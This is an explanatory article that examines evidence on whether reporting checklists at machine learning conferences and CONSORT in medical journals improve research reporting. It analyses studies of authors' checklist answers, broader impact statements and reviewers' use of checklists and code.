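# Do reporting checklists at machine learning venues change research practice?

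## What is a reporting checklist, and what would count as success?

A reporting checklist is a list of questions about a research paper's contents that authors answer when they submit the paper to a journal or conference. Medical journals began using checklists in the 1990s, and most large machine learning conferences have followed since 2019, at first with questions on code, data and statistics and later with questions on ethics and effects on society. The organisers hope that authors who must answer these questions will write fuller papers and do more careful research. Whether that happens matters outside the conferences too. Companies that build AI models describe their safety evaluations (tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or of whether its safeguards hold) in documents called system cards, and rules on what those documents must contain are based on much the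 same hope.

In medicine, a checklist usually comes from a reporting guideline, an agreed minimum list of what a given type of study must report. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), for trials that assign treatments to patients at random. The current version, set out in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. One item requires authors to state "Who generated the random allocation sequence and the method used". Another requires them to state whether the staff who enrolled patients had access to that sequence. Access matters because a doctor who can see that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back a patient who seems too ill for it, and then the two groups no longer match.

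The items for machine learning are similar. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reprints the checklist that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, used in 2019. Authors had to indicate whether their paper reported "The exact number of evaluation runs", "Clearly defined error bars", the range of hyperparameters they had tried (settings chosen before training a model), and how they had picked the best ones. Readers need these facts to judge a claim that a new method beats an old one, because the better score may come from a single lucky run, or from tuning the new method for weeks while leaving the old one on its default settings.

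Researchers who study checklists mostly measure completeness of reporting, which is the share of required items that a reader can find in the paper, regardless of what the authors ticked. They also distinguish three levels of pressure from a venue. Endorsement means that a journal recommends a guideline in its instructions but doesn't require its use or check compliance. A mandate requires authors to submit the checklist or report, whether or not anyone checks its content. Verification means that someone other than the author compares the answers with the paper, code or data. Without verification, box-ticking can go undetected, meaning that authors answer to satisfy the rule but change neither the paper nor the research.

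### From CONSORT to the conference checklists

Advice on reporting medical studies is much older than CONSORT. In *Guidelines for Reporting Medical Research*, Johansen and Thomsen (2016) trace it to a 1938 textbook chapter and note that in 1988 an international committee of journal editors told authors to describe their statistics fully enough for a reviewer to verify the results. Two initiatives that proposed standards for trial reports in 1994 led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996, which was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Meanwhile, guidelines for other kinds of study multiplied. Pineau and colleagues counted more than 400 guidelines in the register of the EQUATOR Network, which collects them for health research.

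Machine learning researchers took up reporting checklists because they were worried about the reliability of their field's results. Pineau and colleagues describe new methods that turned out to be no better than older ones after a proper hyperparameter search, and a field that seldom quantified uncertainty. They also cite an attempt to reproduce 255 papers, which succeeded 85% of the time when the original authors helped and 4% of the time when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the gap may overstate the effect of their help. Still, it suggested that much of the problem was information missing from papers, which a checklist is a natural way to address.

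The organisers based their checklist largely on the one the journal *Nature* uses for life-sciences articles. They proposed it at NeurIPS in late 2018 and first tried it on the final versions of that year's accepted papers, which were due in January 2019. They then clarified the wording and cut some redundant questions. They made the checklist compulsory for NeurIPS 2019, and authors filled it in at submission in May and again with the final version in October. Authors could answer each question yes, no or not applicable, and could add a comment.

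Other venues followed. EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), adapted a checklist in 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) dates the checklists at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI to 2021 and the one at ICML, another large machine learning conference, to 2023. ICLR, the remaining conference of the five in that study, introduced only a guideline in 2022, which invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement. The ICML date is disputable, because Pineau and colleagues wrote that ICML had already adapted their list in 2020.

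The 2021 NeurIPS checklist also went beyond reproducibility to cover research ethics and societal impact. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) describes how ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that the main NLP conferences share, combined that list with three others to make its Responsible NLP Research checklist. Two of them, a reproducibility checklist and a separate set of ethics questions, had been used at the 2021 conference of the North American NLP association, and the third was another group's proposed checklist on responsible data use. The combined checklist has five parent questions, such as whether the work involved human participants, and 18 others that ask for details. An author who answers No or N/A to a parent question need not justify anything beneath it.

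### The rules at NeurIPS in 2026

NeurIPS authors now answer each checklist question Yes, No or N/A and add a short justification. A paper without the checklist faces desk rejection, meaning the organisers reject it before review. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) has no checklist rule of its own and refers authors to the main-track handbook for policies.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the checklist in the submitted PDF, where it doesn't count toward the nine-page limit. Accepted papers include it again in the final version, so readers can see the answers. Its stated purpose is to help authors "reflect on a wide variety of issues", including reproducibility, transparency, ethics and societal impact.

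The organisers tell reviewers that answering No to some checklist questions "is typically not grounds for rejection", and that authors should be rewarded rather than punished for being open about the limits of their work. This leniency makes sense because authors would learn to answer Yes if reviewers punished every No. But it also means that an author can leave something out, admit it, and still comply fully with the rule. Under the handbook, reviewers can use the checklist when preparing a review, but they don't have to.

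### From a ticked box to a result that holds up

People who ask whether checklists work can mean quite different things. For a checklist to make published findings more reliable in the way its designers intend, a whole series of things has to go right:

1. The authors answer the questions truthfully.
2. The paper reports more than it otherwise would have.
3. Reviewers act on what they read.
4. Researchers do the research itself better.
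5. Independent teams reproduce the results.

Pineau and colleagues ended their account of NeurIPS 2019 with a list of largely similar open questions. They did not know how accurate the checklist answers were, how the checklist affected the quality of the final paper, or whether it made reviewing more reliable. They wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that it affected the quality of the work.

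Authors can answer a checklist truthfully without making their papers more complete. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, explain that the early NLP checklist required authors to indicate whether they had included each piece of information, but not to include it, so they could honestly answer No and leave the paper unchanged. Conversely, a student who fills in the form carelessly may still notice that the paper never mentions the number of runs, and add it. The recorded answers would look poor even though the checklist had improved the paper. Added details may also be false. Johansen and Thomsen relay a concern that guidelines encourage some authors to fabricate details in order to comply.

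A fuller paper also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the extra material. Much of it goes into appendices, and NeurIPS tells reviewers they don't have to read supplementary material. Medicine has had the same problem for longer. According to Johansen and Thomsen, neither journal editors nor peer reviewers want full responsibility for checking whether papers follow a guideline, and editors have called the task burdensome and outside their competence.

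The hardest step is probably from changing reporting to changing research. Pineau and colleagues support their case with the pre-flight checklists that Boeing introduced in 1935 after a prototype crashed, and with surgical checklists. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a crew runs through its list before take-off, while there is still time to fix problems, whereas authors fill in a reporting checklist after the experiments are over. They can still compute error bars from existing runs, but in a clinical trial they cannot hide the sequence of treatment assignments from staff who have already seen it.

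A trial team that reports that its recruiters had access to the allocation sequence has fully satisfied that CONSORT item, but the trial is as open to bias as before. Readers benefit because they know to discount the result. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT is not an instrument for assessing quality and contains no recommendations on how to design, conduct or analyse a trial. They do expect an indirect benefit, because the items draw attention to issues that researchers should consider when they plan. This is reasonable to expect of researchers who will submit again next year and know which questions are coming. But such learning is slow, so counting the items reported in this year's papers cannot test whether it happens.

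Researchers also define reproducibility differently. Pineau and colleagues define it narrowly, as getting consistent results when repeating an experiment with the same data and the same analytical tools. They use other terms for harder tests, calling a finding replicable if it holds up with new data and robust if it holds up under a different analysis of the same data. Coakley and colleagues define reproducibility more broadly, as independent investigators drawing the same conclusions by following the original team's documentation. A flawed program can easily pass the narrow test, because everyone who runs it will reproduce its mistakes.

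Good documentation helps under either definition, but it doesn't guarantee success under either. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven kinds of information in papers, such as code, data splits and hardware, and caution that a paper with all seven may still fail to reproduce. Shared code may not run. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers that applied language models to programming tasks, some of which had badges from conference committees for their shared code and data. The badges often showed that the material existed, but did not consistently show that an outsider could run it.

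Even if results have become easier to reproduce, the checklist may not be the cause. Researchers may share code because their colleagues expect it, because free hosting makes it easy, or because shared code attracts users. Whether a study can separate the checklist's effect from these other causes depends on how it makes its comparison.

### What different studies can show

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers count what papers reported before a checklist was introduced and what they reported afterwards. Johansen and Thomsen describe one such study, which compared randomised trials published in 1994 with trials published in 1998, two years after the first CONSORT statement. The investigators split the checklist into 40 items. The 1994 reports contained 23.4 of them on average, and the 1998 reports contained 3.7 more. This design can show that reporting changed but not why, because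 anything else that happened between 1994 and 1998 could also explain the difference.

Much besides checklists changed in machine learning between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the number of papers at the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied rose from 1,206 to 12,026. The later papers therefore come from a much larger and largely different group of authors, who use different tools and work on different problems.

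A trend comparison deals with part of this. Researchers measure how fast reporting was improving before the checklist and check whether it improved faster afterwards. At NeurIPS, Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with openly available code grew by about 5.0 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018, and by about 4.9 points a year from 2019 to 2024. The trend comparison therefore shows no speed-up after the checklist, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a large gain to it.

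The weak point of a before-and-after comparison is its assumption that the old trend would have continued. A share cannot rise above 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and a checklist that only delayed the slowdown would produce no visible acceleration. Researchers also need enough years of data before and after the checklist, and the right starting date. For ICML, Coakley and colleagues had only two years of papers with the checklist, 2023 and 2024, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. If Pineau and colleagues are right that ICML adapted the checklist in 2020, the "before" period includes at least one year in which a checklist was already in use. Authors may also choose where to submit partly because of the requirements, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing venues with and without a checklist has the same problem. Hopewell and colleagues found better reporting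 in journals that endorse CONSORT, but accept that this cannot prove a causal effect.

A randomised trial removes most of these doubts. The investigators randomly choose which manuscripts get the checklist, or which get an editor who enforces it, and then compare the two groups. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the checklist. However, the result covers only what the investigators measured, and the easiest thing to measure is how complete the manuscripts are. A trial is also poor at detecting gradual changes in what a whole field expects, because they affect authors in both groups.

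Machine learning conferences could run trials of this kind. The NeurIPS organisers already conduct randomised experiments on their review process, and in 2014 they sent a tenth of submissions to two independent groups of reviewers, who disagreed on about a quarter of them. Because reviewers disagree that often, a trial would need a great many papers to detect a modest effect of the checklist on acceptance, though it might need fewer to detect an effect on what papers report. The larger obstacle is that once every author must submit the checklist, there is no group without one, and a trial can only compare versions of the checklist or degrees of enforcement.

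## Do authors answer the questions accurately and with care?

Checking whether a checklist answer is true requires reading the paper, and few researchers have done this for many papers. Most studies look only at the answers. Contradictions, empty boxes and identical answers throughout a form are signs that an author took little care, but a form without them may still contain false answers.

### Code that authors said they had provided

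NeurIPS 2019 offered a rare chance to check one of the checklist answers, because authors and reviewers separately reported whether code had been provided with a submission. About 40% of authors said they had provided it. Pineau and colleagues counted a claim as confirmed if at least one reviewer agreed, which happened for 71.5% of the claims, or 28.6% of all submissions (0.40 × 0.715). In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge start from a more exact 38.8% and arrive at 27.7%, so the true rate was probably near 28%. For roughly 750 of the 6,743 submissions, authors said they had provided code but no reviewer reported seeing any.

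The 750 claims were not necessarily all false. Reviewers may have overlooked code in supplementary files. More importantly, the conference expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the deadline for the final version, so an author who planned to release code in October could tick Yes in May in good faith. Magnusson and colleagues found this confusion in comments on NLP checklists, where authors who intended to share their code after acceptance variously answered Yes, No or N/A. Many of the NeurIPS authors did eventually release their code, as 74.4% of accepted papers had code by the final deadline.

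The check was also lenient because one reviewer's word was enough, even if that reviewer had not opened the files. Reviewers reported code in 5,298 responses but had looked at it in only 2,255. So the check shows whether something was attached, but it doesn't show whether it was the right code or whether it ran.

The answers about statistics at the same conference are suspicious for a different reason. For 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the measures or statistics they used, yet for 36% they said error bars did not apply to their results. Error bars show how much a result varies, for example when researchers train the same model again from a different random starting point. A paper that consists of proofs doesn't need them, but theory was the primary subject of only 9% of submissions. For 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments.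 Even if error bars were marked as not applicable for all of the other 11%, authors must have said for at least 25% of all submissions that they had described their experiments and that error bars did not apply.

Some of those authors may have had a good reason to answer N/A, such as results that consist of sample images. But someone who ran each experiment only once might also choose N/A to avoid admitting a gap by answering No. Pineau and colleagues found the combination surprising but did not check the papers to see which explanation was right.

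### Forms with the same answer from top to bottom

Magnusson and colleagues studied far more checklists but had no papers to compare them with. The organisers of four NLP conferences (EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021) gave them the anonymised answers for 13,655 submissions, along with the decision on each. The researchers removed submissions that authors had withdrawn or organisers had rejected before review, leaving 10,405. The checklists had 19 different items in total, 16 of which appeared at all four conferences. Authors answered Yes to 62.7% of the questions.

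The researchers grouped submissions by their number of Yes answers and found that groups with more Yes answers generally had higher acceptance rates. With the four conferences combined, the number of Yes answers accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53), though it accounted for less within any single conference. However, authors who answered Yes to every question had a lower acceptance rate than the average author at every conference.

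| Conference | Submissions with Yes to every item | Acceptance rate compared with the conference average |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 134 (4.5%) | 9.9 points lower |
| NAACL 2021 | 79 (6.4%) | 3.3 points lower |
| ACL 2021 | 213 (7.3%) | 8.2 points lower |
| EMNLP 2021 | 238 (7.3%) | 6.7 points lower |

Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these forms do not describe the papers they came with. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit, and giving the same answer throughout was about as close as they could get to skipping it. Answering Yes also looks better than answering No. An author who rushed the checklist presumably took less care over the paper too, and reviewers who judged the paper by its contents would have rated it lower regardless of the form.

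Part of the gap may instead be due to the type of paper. One checklist item was a complete description of how any new data had been collected, and authors who had collected none were supposed to answer N/A. Anyone who truthfully answered Yes to everything must therefore have collected new data. About 44.5% of submissions involved new data, and their acceptance rate was 5.1 points lower than that of the rest, or nearly 3 points below the average for all submissions. This difference could account for most of the shortfall at NAACL 2021, but less than half of it at the other three conferences. The most likely explanation for the rest is still that some authors answered Yes insincerely.

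At NAACL 2021, where authors could leave items blank, 89 submissions left the whole checklist blank, and their acceptance rate was 24.1 points below average. Across the four conferences, 94 authors answered N/A to every question, which could be honest for a paper without experiments. At three of the four, they were accepted about as often as everyone else or more often. Only one author answered No to everything. In total, 848 submissions, or 8.2%, gave the same answer to every question.

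One checklist item served as an attention check by asking whether the paper describes its mathematical setting, algorithm or model. Nearly every paper does, so an author who answered No or N/A was probably not reading. Only 2.8% gave either answer. But the item cannot detect an author who ticks Yes without reading, and Yes was by far the most common answer among authors who gave the same answer to every item. Counting uniform answers also misses an author who ticks Yes seventeen times and N/A twice to appear careful.

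### The published checklists of EMNLP 2025

EMNLP 2025 released the checklists of its accepted papers. In a study that appeared in August 2026, Jinnath and Zhao collected 3,214 of them, 1,809 from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier for papers with a narrower contribution or a less exhaustive evaluation. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers. The researchers used a language model to extract the ticks and comments from the files, compared 2,911 extracted items with the originals by hand, and found three errors. The data are therefore reliable, and most of the doubts concern how the researchers interpreted them.

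Jinnath and Zhao first looked at how authors explained a No to a detailed question when the rules required an explanation. They classed an explanation of more than ten words as adequate and one of one to ten words as brief. Of the 2,074 No answers that required an explanation in the main-conference checklists, 721 had a brief one and 213 had an empty box. Jinnath and Zhao describe these as poor or bad-faith and calculate that they make up 44.9% of the total. The figure for Findings was 44.6%.

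Word count is a crude measure of quality, as they acknowledge. An appendix gives a sample explanation for not discussing a licence, "The artifacts are used with their original license," which their own rule would class as inadequate because it has only eight words. Longer explanations can also be flawed. Their example of an adequate one is from an author who neither uses nor releases datasets or models, so licensing does not apply, which sounds like a reason to answer N/A instead of No. The 213 empty boxes are better evidence because an empty box cannot count as an explanation. These make up about 10% of the cases, so at least that share of Nos lack a proper explanation. Finding out how much higher the share is would require reading the brief explanations.

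Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and this will probably be the study's best-known figure. Every author had to answer the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Elsewhere in the paper, Jinnath and Zhao count 223 No answers to it at the main conference, which is 12% of 1,809 checklists; 53% would be about 960. They most likely added more than 700 N/A answers to the Nos, but they don't say so.

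Answering No means something different from answering N/A. An author who answers No admits to leaving out a discussion of risks, but doesn't claim that there are none. Jinnath and Zhao treat No as a claim of no risk when they write that one in six authors who claim their work is free of risk gave no explanation. N/A comes closer to that claim, since it implies that there was nothing to discuss. That may well be right for a study of word order in a dead language, but it almost certainly isn't for a new chatbot. About one author in eight admitted to not discussing risks, and perhaps another two in five considered the question irrelevant, some of them with good reason.

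Contradictions are a more objective sign of inaccurate answers. The researchers counted a contradiction when an author answered No to a general question and Yes to a detailed one beneath it, for example by denying any use of human annotators and then confirming that an ethics board had approved the work with them. The abstract reports contradictions in 6% of checklists, but the body of the paper reports them in 15.5% at the main conference (281 papers) and 18.1% in Findings, or nearly 17% overall. The larger figures are more credible, because the paper breaks down the main conference figure by part of the checklist.

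That breakdown also suggests that some authors misunderstood a general question. Of the 281 papers, 171 had a contradiction in the part that begins "Did you use or create scientific artifacts?" In the checklist an artifact can be code, a dataset or a model, but an author who has only downloaded a standard dataset may not think of it as a scientific artifact. Such an author could answer No by mistake, then truthfully confirm having cited the dataset's creators. This part also has six detailed questions, more than any other, and the extra chances for a contradiction explain some of the excess. At the other extreme, the part on AI assistants, which has a plainly worded general question and one detailed one, had contradictions in 12 papers.

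Jinnath and Zhao also examined which sections of their papers authors cited to support their answers. Authors cited the same section an average of 2.4 times, and in 132 main-conference checklists the average was above four. One author gave more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. The researchers regard this repetition as laziness that makes answers hard to verify. It can be, but a well-organised paper may describe its model size, hyperparameters and software in one section on experimental setup, and readers then need repeated references to that section.

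None of this tests the truth of the Yes answers, which made up 57.8% of all answers at the main conference. The researchers noticed that some authors claimed to have discussed risks but cited a limitations section that covered only technical details. They didn't count how often this happened. They linked most of the cited sections to the answers, which makes a systematic check possible, but they write that they had no time to do one. The sample also leaves out rejected papers, whose authors may have been less careful.

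### The same mismatch in medical journals

Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) did that kind of check in medicine, on a tiny scale. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported ...?*, they randomly picked 12 randomised trials from three journals that require a CONSORT checklist and publish the one the authors submitted. They first checked whether each team had used the right form. CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, such as cluster trials, which randomise whole groups like schools or clinics instead of individuals. Six of the 12 trials needed an extension, but none of those six teams had used it. The extensions had come out between 2008 and 2012, and all six teams submitted their papers after May 2015.

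For the other six trials, the researchers compared the checklist with the published paper on the six items that matter most for judging bias, including how the investigators generated the random sequence, how they concealed it and who knew which patients got which treatment. Every item matched in only one paper. The worst result was for generating the random sequence, which only one of the six papers described adequately. In another trial, the authors ticked the item on concealing the sequence, but their paper said only that they had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and that someone had picked a card blindly for each participant. A reader can't tell whether anyone could have known or changed the assignment before it took effect.

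The main result, that one paper in 12 used the right checklist and matched it, makes the problem look worse than the evidence warrants. Blanco and colleagues counted an item as only partly consistent if the information was in the paper but not where the authors had said it was, which is a nuisance for readers but not a false claim. They also compared a checklist from the time of submission with a paper that had since gone through review, so some text may have changed in between. The sample was also very small. With one full match in six papers, a 95% confidence interval for the share of matching papers runs from below 1% to about 64%. The study shows that a completed CONSORT checklist doesn't guarantee a complete paper, but it doesn't establish how often the two disagree.

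### From broader impact statements to a tick

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every author to include a section on the broader impact of their work, including its possible good and bad effects on society. This was more demanding than a checklist question. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers told reviewers to check whether the section was adequate, but would not reject a paper because of it alone. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply.

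In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Most were short, with an average of 169 words and a median of 138, even though the section didn't count toward the page limit. Authors may have been following the organisers' example of a suitable statement, which had 191 words. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and similar issues.

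To count how many authors had in effect declined, the researchers treated every statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the remaining 361. They classed 185, or 10%, as opting out. They found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs, so another reader might have arrived at a share anywhere from about 7% to 11%. The share varied much more by subject. A quarter of theory authors opted out, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The other theory authors wrote something even though they had explicit permission not to.

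Authors tended to emphasize positive effects over negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", and about twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. It can miss benefits, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals is probably claiming one without using any word on the list. But the counts agree with an earlier close reading of 300 statements, which they cite, where some authors left out negative effects or said there were none.

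They attribute this partly to incentives and partly to instructions. Authors did not have to meet a standard of quality and had little to gain by admitting serious harms. The official guidance was thin, and authors understood the task in very different ways. Some discussed only effects on their own technical field, others discussed only effects within the next few months, and some wrote about reproducibility. A few may have followed the habits of grant applications, which use a "broader impacts" section to advertise benefits.

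For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers about the NeurIPS broader impact statement. They received 50 responses, about 37 of them from people who had submitted to the conference. Most had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three quarters of the submitters thought it had played no part in the decision on their paper, and nearly 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it," and another commented, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." But some who supported the requirement valued having to think the question through. Examples would have helped, according to 92% of respondents. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong feelings about the rule are probably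 overrepresented.

The new ethics process had consequences for a few papers. Reviewers could flag a submission for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent ethics advisers 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. But the conference had received more than 9,400 submissions, so an author could safely assume that nobody would challenge a perfunctory impact statement.

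NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. That year's organisers explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist replaced the section with a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts, and they could put the discussion wherever it fitted. The discussion now counted toward the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine to make room. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the extra page for another experiment instead. They also warned that the change would make it harder to track what authors wrote about society, because the text no longer needed its own heading.

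An author can now comply in a sentence or two. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answered No to the current question, which covers positive and negative impacts. The authors wrote that their introduction briefly mentions a benefit and added, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." The answer is accurate and frank, and at more than twenty words it would easily pass Jinnath and Zhao's length test. But the question's instructions, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), require authors who answer No to explain why, and this answer gives no reason. Under the 2020 rule, the authors would have had to write about the harms or state that the section did not apply.

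### Careless authors or unclear questions?

Some of these failures are hard to explain except by carelessness. Some authors left explanations empty despite simple instructions, and six trial teams used the wrong CONSORT form when the right one had been available for years. Carelessness also at least partly explains the uniform Yes answers.

Yet most authors do seem to read the questions. The best evidence comes from EMNLP, where in 2021 the organisers reworded an item about the spread of results. The 2020 version called for "expected validation performance", as defined in a particular earlier paper, or another measure of how results vary with the number of hyperparameter trials. The new version called for ordinary summary statistics such as a mean, a variance or error bars. Authors who ticked boxes at random, or Yes by reflex, would not have noticed the new wording, but the share of Yes answers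 changed by 27.3 percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues found that, apart from the items affected by such changes to the form, no item's answers differed by more than 6.6 points between conferences.

Many authors are also willing to give unflattering answers. For a quarter of the NLP submissions, authors answered No when asked about a downloadable version of the data, and more than half of authors did not claim to have provided code.

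If authors read the questions, bad wording can seriously distort their answers, and the worst problem is the definition of N/A. The NeurIPS form reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025) defines it as either "not applicable" or "not available", which mean nearly opposite things. An author whose paper has no experiments and an author who never calculated the error bars could both follow the general instructions and answer N/A to the question about error bars. More recent guidelines define N/A separately for individual questions, but the definitions differ. N/A means that the work has no societal impact when it answers the societal impact question, and that the authors have not read the NeurIPS code of ethics when it answers the question about conforming to that code. Adding up N/A answers across a checklist therefore combines statements that have little to do with each other.

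Blanco and colleagues found a similar fault in CONSORT. Its item on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment, began with "If done". Authors who had not used blinding could conclude that they had nothing to report, although readers need to know that the trial was not blinded. Blanco and colleagues recommended deleting the phrase.

Effort also varies between questions on the same form. At EMNLP 2025, 17.1% of authors who answered No to the question about risks left the explanation empty, compared with 3.1% for the question about describing the use of AI assistants. General carelessness would not produce such a difference. Someone who used a grammar checker can say so in a few words, but explaining why a paper ignored risks takes some thought, and there may be no good reason to give.

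Authors answered Yes to every question on 664 forms and No to every question on one. They believe, rightly or wrongly, that Yes is safer, and neither carelessness nor bad wording explains the imbalance. The organisers have said that No is acceptable, but evidently not everyone is convinced. An undeserved Yes also carries little risk, because hardly anyone compares the answers with the paper.

None of these studies measured deliberate deception. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an author who invented the results can still answer Yes to every item. It concludes that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", but the answers don't verify intention either. Better wording would help an author who can't tell whether promised code counts as provided code, and a form that rejects contradictory answers would catch some mistakes.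 To find a false Yes from an author who understood the question, someone would still have to check the paper, and often the code as well.

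## Do reviewers use the answers?

Reviewers could catch many false answers, because they read the paper and can usually see the checklist too, but it is hard to observe whether they do. Conference organisers have asked reviewers what they thought of the checklist, and researchers have compared authors' answers with scores and acceptance decisions. Neither method can show that a reviewer changed a judgement because of an answer.

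### What reviewers said

The NeurIPS 2019 organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission, and Pineau and colleagues report that 34% said yes. The rest said either that the answers weren't useful or that they hadn't read them, so at least a third of reviewers had read the answers, and possibly many more.

In 2021, two NLP conferences, NAACL and ACL, asked their reviewers almost the same question. Magnusson and colleagues report that 17.0% found the answers very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. If "somewhat useful" counts as a yes, 77% of the responses were favourable, more than twice the share at NeurIPS.

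But the two surveys can't be compared directly. NLP reviewers had no way to say that they hadn't read the answers, so anyone who had skipped them but responded anyway had to pick one of the three options, and "somewhat useful" is the least committal. NeurIPS reviewers had no middle option. If every NLP reviewer who chose "somewhat useful" would have said no without that option, the favourable share at the NLP conferences falls to 17%, half the NeurIPS figure. Magnusson and colleagues also combined the responses for each paper by majority vote. If they calculated the percentages from the combined responses, the figure for the most popular option is probably too high.

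Some "not useful" responses reflect a poor fit between the checklist and the paper. Magnusson and colleagues read comments from authors whose reviewers mostly found the answers not useful. Some of these authors had trained no models or had taken their hyperparameters from earlier work. In the track that covers linguistic theory and psycholinguistics, authors answered N/A to 33.7% of the questions, 14.6 percentage points more than authors in general. Reviewers of papers like these might learn nothing from the answers even if they read them all.

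At NeurIPS, reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores, and the papers they reviewed were more likely to be accepted. Pineau and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors. It is at least as plausible that reviewers tend to find the answers useful when they already like the paper. The answers point to real content when a paper is thorough, but a reviewer who has decided that the idea isn't new hardly needs to know the number of runs. Reviewers who had read the answers were also more confident in their assessments than those who hadn't, whether or not they found the answers useful. This doesn't show that the checklist made anyone more confident, because conscientious reviewers probably read more and feel surer of their judgement.

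### What reviewers did with code

The NeurIPS 2019 survey is more informative about code, because the organisers asked reviewers what they had done as well as what they thought. Reviewers reported having code in 5,298 responses. They had looked at it in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful for their review in 1,315 (25%). In another 3,881 responses, reviewers had no code but wished they did. They might not have used it, though, since more than half of the reviewers who had code didn't look at it.

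Pineau and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that so many reviewers looked at the code. Their surprise is reasonable, because the conference didn't expect reviewers to judge a paper's soundness by its code. However, the counts don't show how thoroughly reviewers examined it. Someone who skimmed one file to check a detail and someone who ran the whole program would both have said that they looked.

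Probably few reviewers ran the submitted code. The position paper *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that reviewers work to strict deadlines and have no budget to rerun experiments. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* also warn that submitted code may contain security vulnerabilities and recommend running it only in an isolated environment, which takes time to set up. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers they don't have to run code.

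### Why papers with more Yes answers do better

Papers with more Yes answers have higher acceptance rates, but the link is weaker than it appears from the r² of 0.53 for the four NLP conferences. That value, like those of 0.22 to 0.46 for single conferences, was calculated from the average acceptance rates of groups of papers with the same number of Yes answers. Averaging hides nearly all the differences between individual papers, so the group averages can lie close to a line even when the number of Yes answers barely predicts whether a particular paper is accepted. The overall acceptance rate was 39.4%. Across all questions, the rate was only 0.9 points higher for a Yes, 0.7 points lower for a No and 1.1 points lower for an N/A. With differences this small, the number of Yes answers can explain only about 1% of the variation in decisions on individual papers.

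This weak link would probably exist even if no reviewer read the checklist. A team with enough compute to train its model ten times can report error bars and a proper hyperparameter search, and it will often have stronger results too. The answers to individual questions fit this explanation. Average runtime was the item with the largest advantage, and authors who answered Yes to it had an acceptance rate 4.3 points above average. Authors who report the runtime are probably careful about other things as well, and it is hard to believe that many reviewers recommended a paper because it said how long the training took.

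The type of paper also matters, and at NeurIPS 2019 it seems to have reversed the pattern for some questions. Magnusson and colleagues report that for all but one of the NeurIPS questions on empirical results, the acceptance rate was below average for Yes and above average for N/A, which would not have happened if reviewers had simply rewarded Yes answers. Pineau and colleagues could not explain why papers answering N/A did well, but found that the advantage disappeared when they counted only papers whose reviewers had called the checklist useful. One possible explanation is that many of the N/A answers came from theory papers, which did well for other reasons and whose reviewers had little use for questions about experiments.

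They also would not have produced the low acceptance rates of the NLP papers with a Yes to every question. Reviewers may have ignored those forms, as Magnusson and colleagues conclude, or some may have held them against the authors, and the acceptance rates don't show which happened. A reviewer who saw that the authors claimed to describe newly collected data when the paper had none might have trusted the rest of the paper less.

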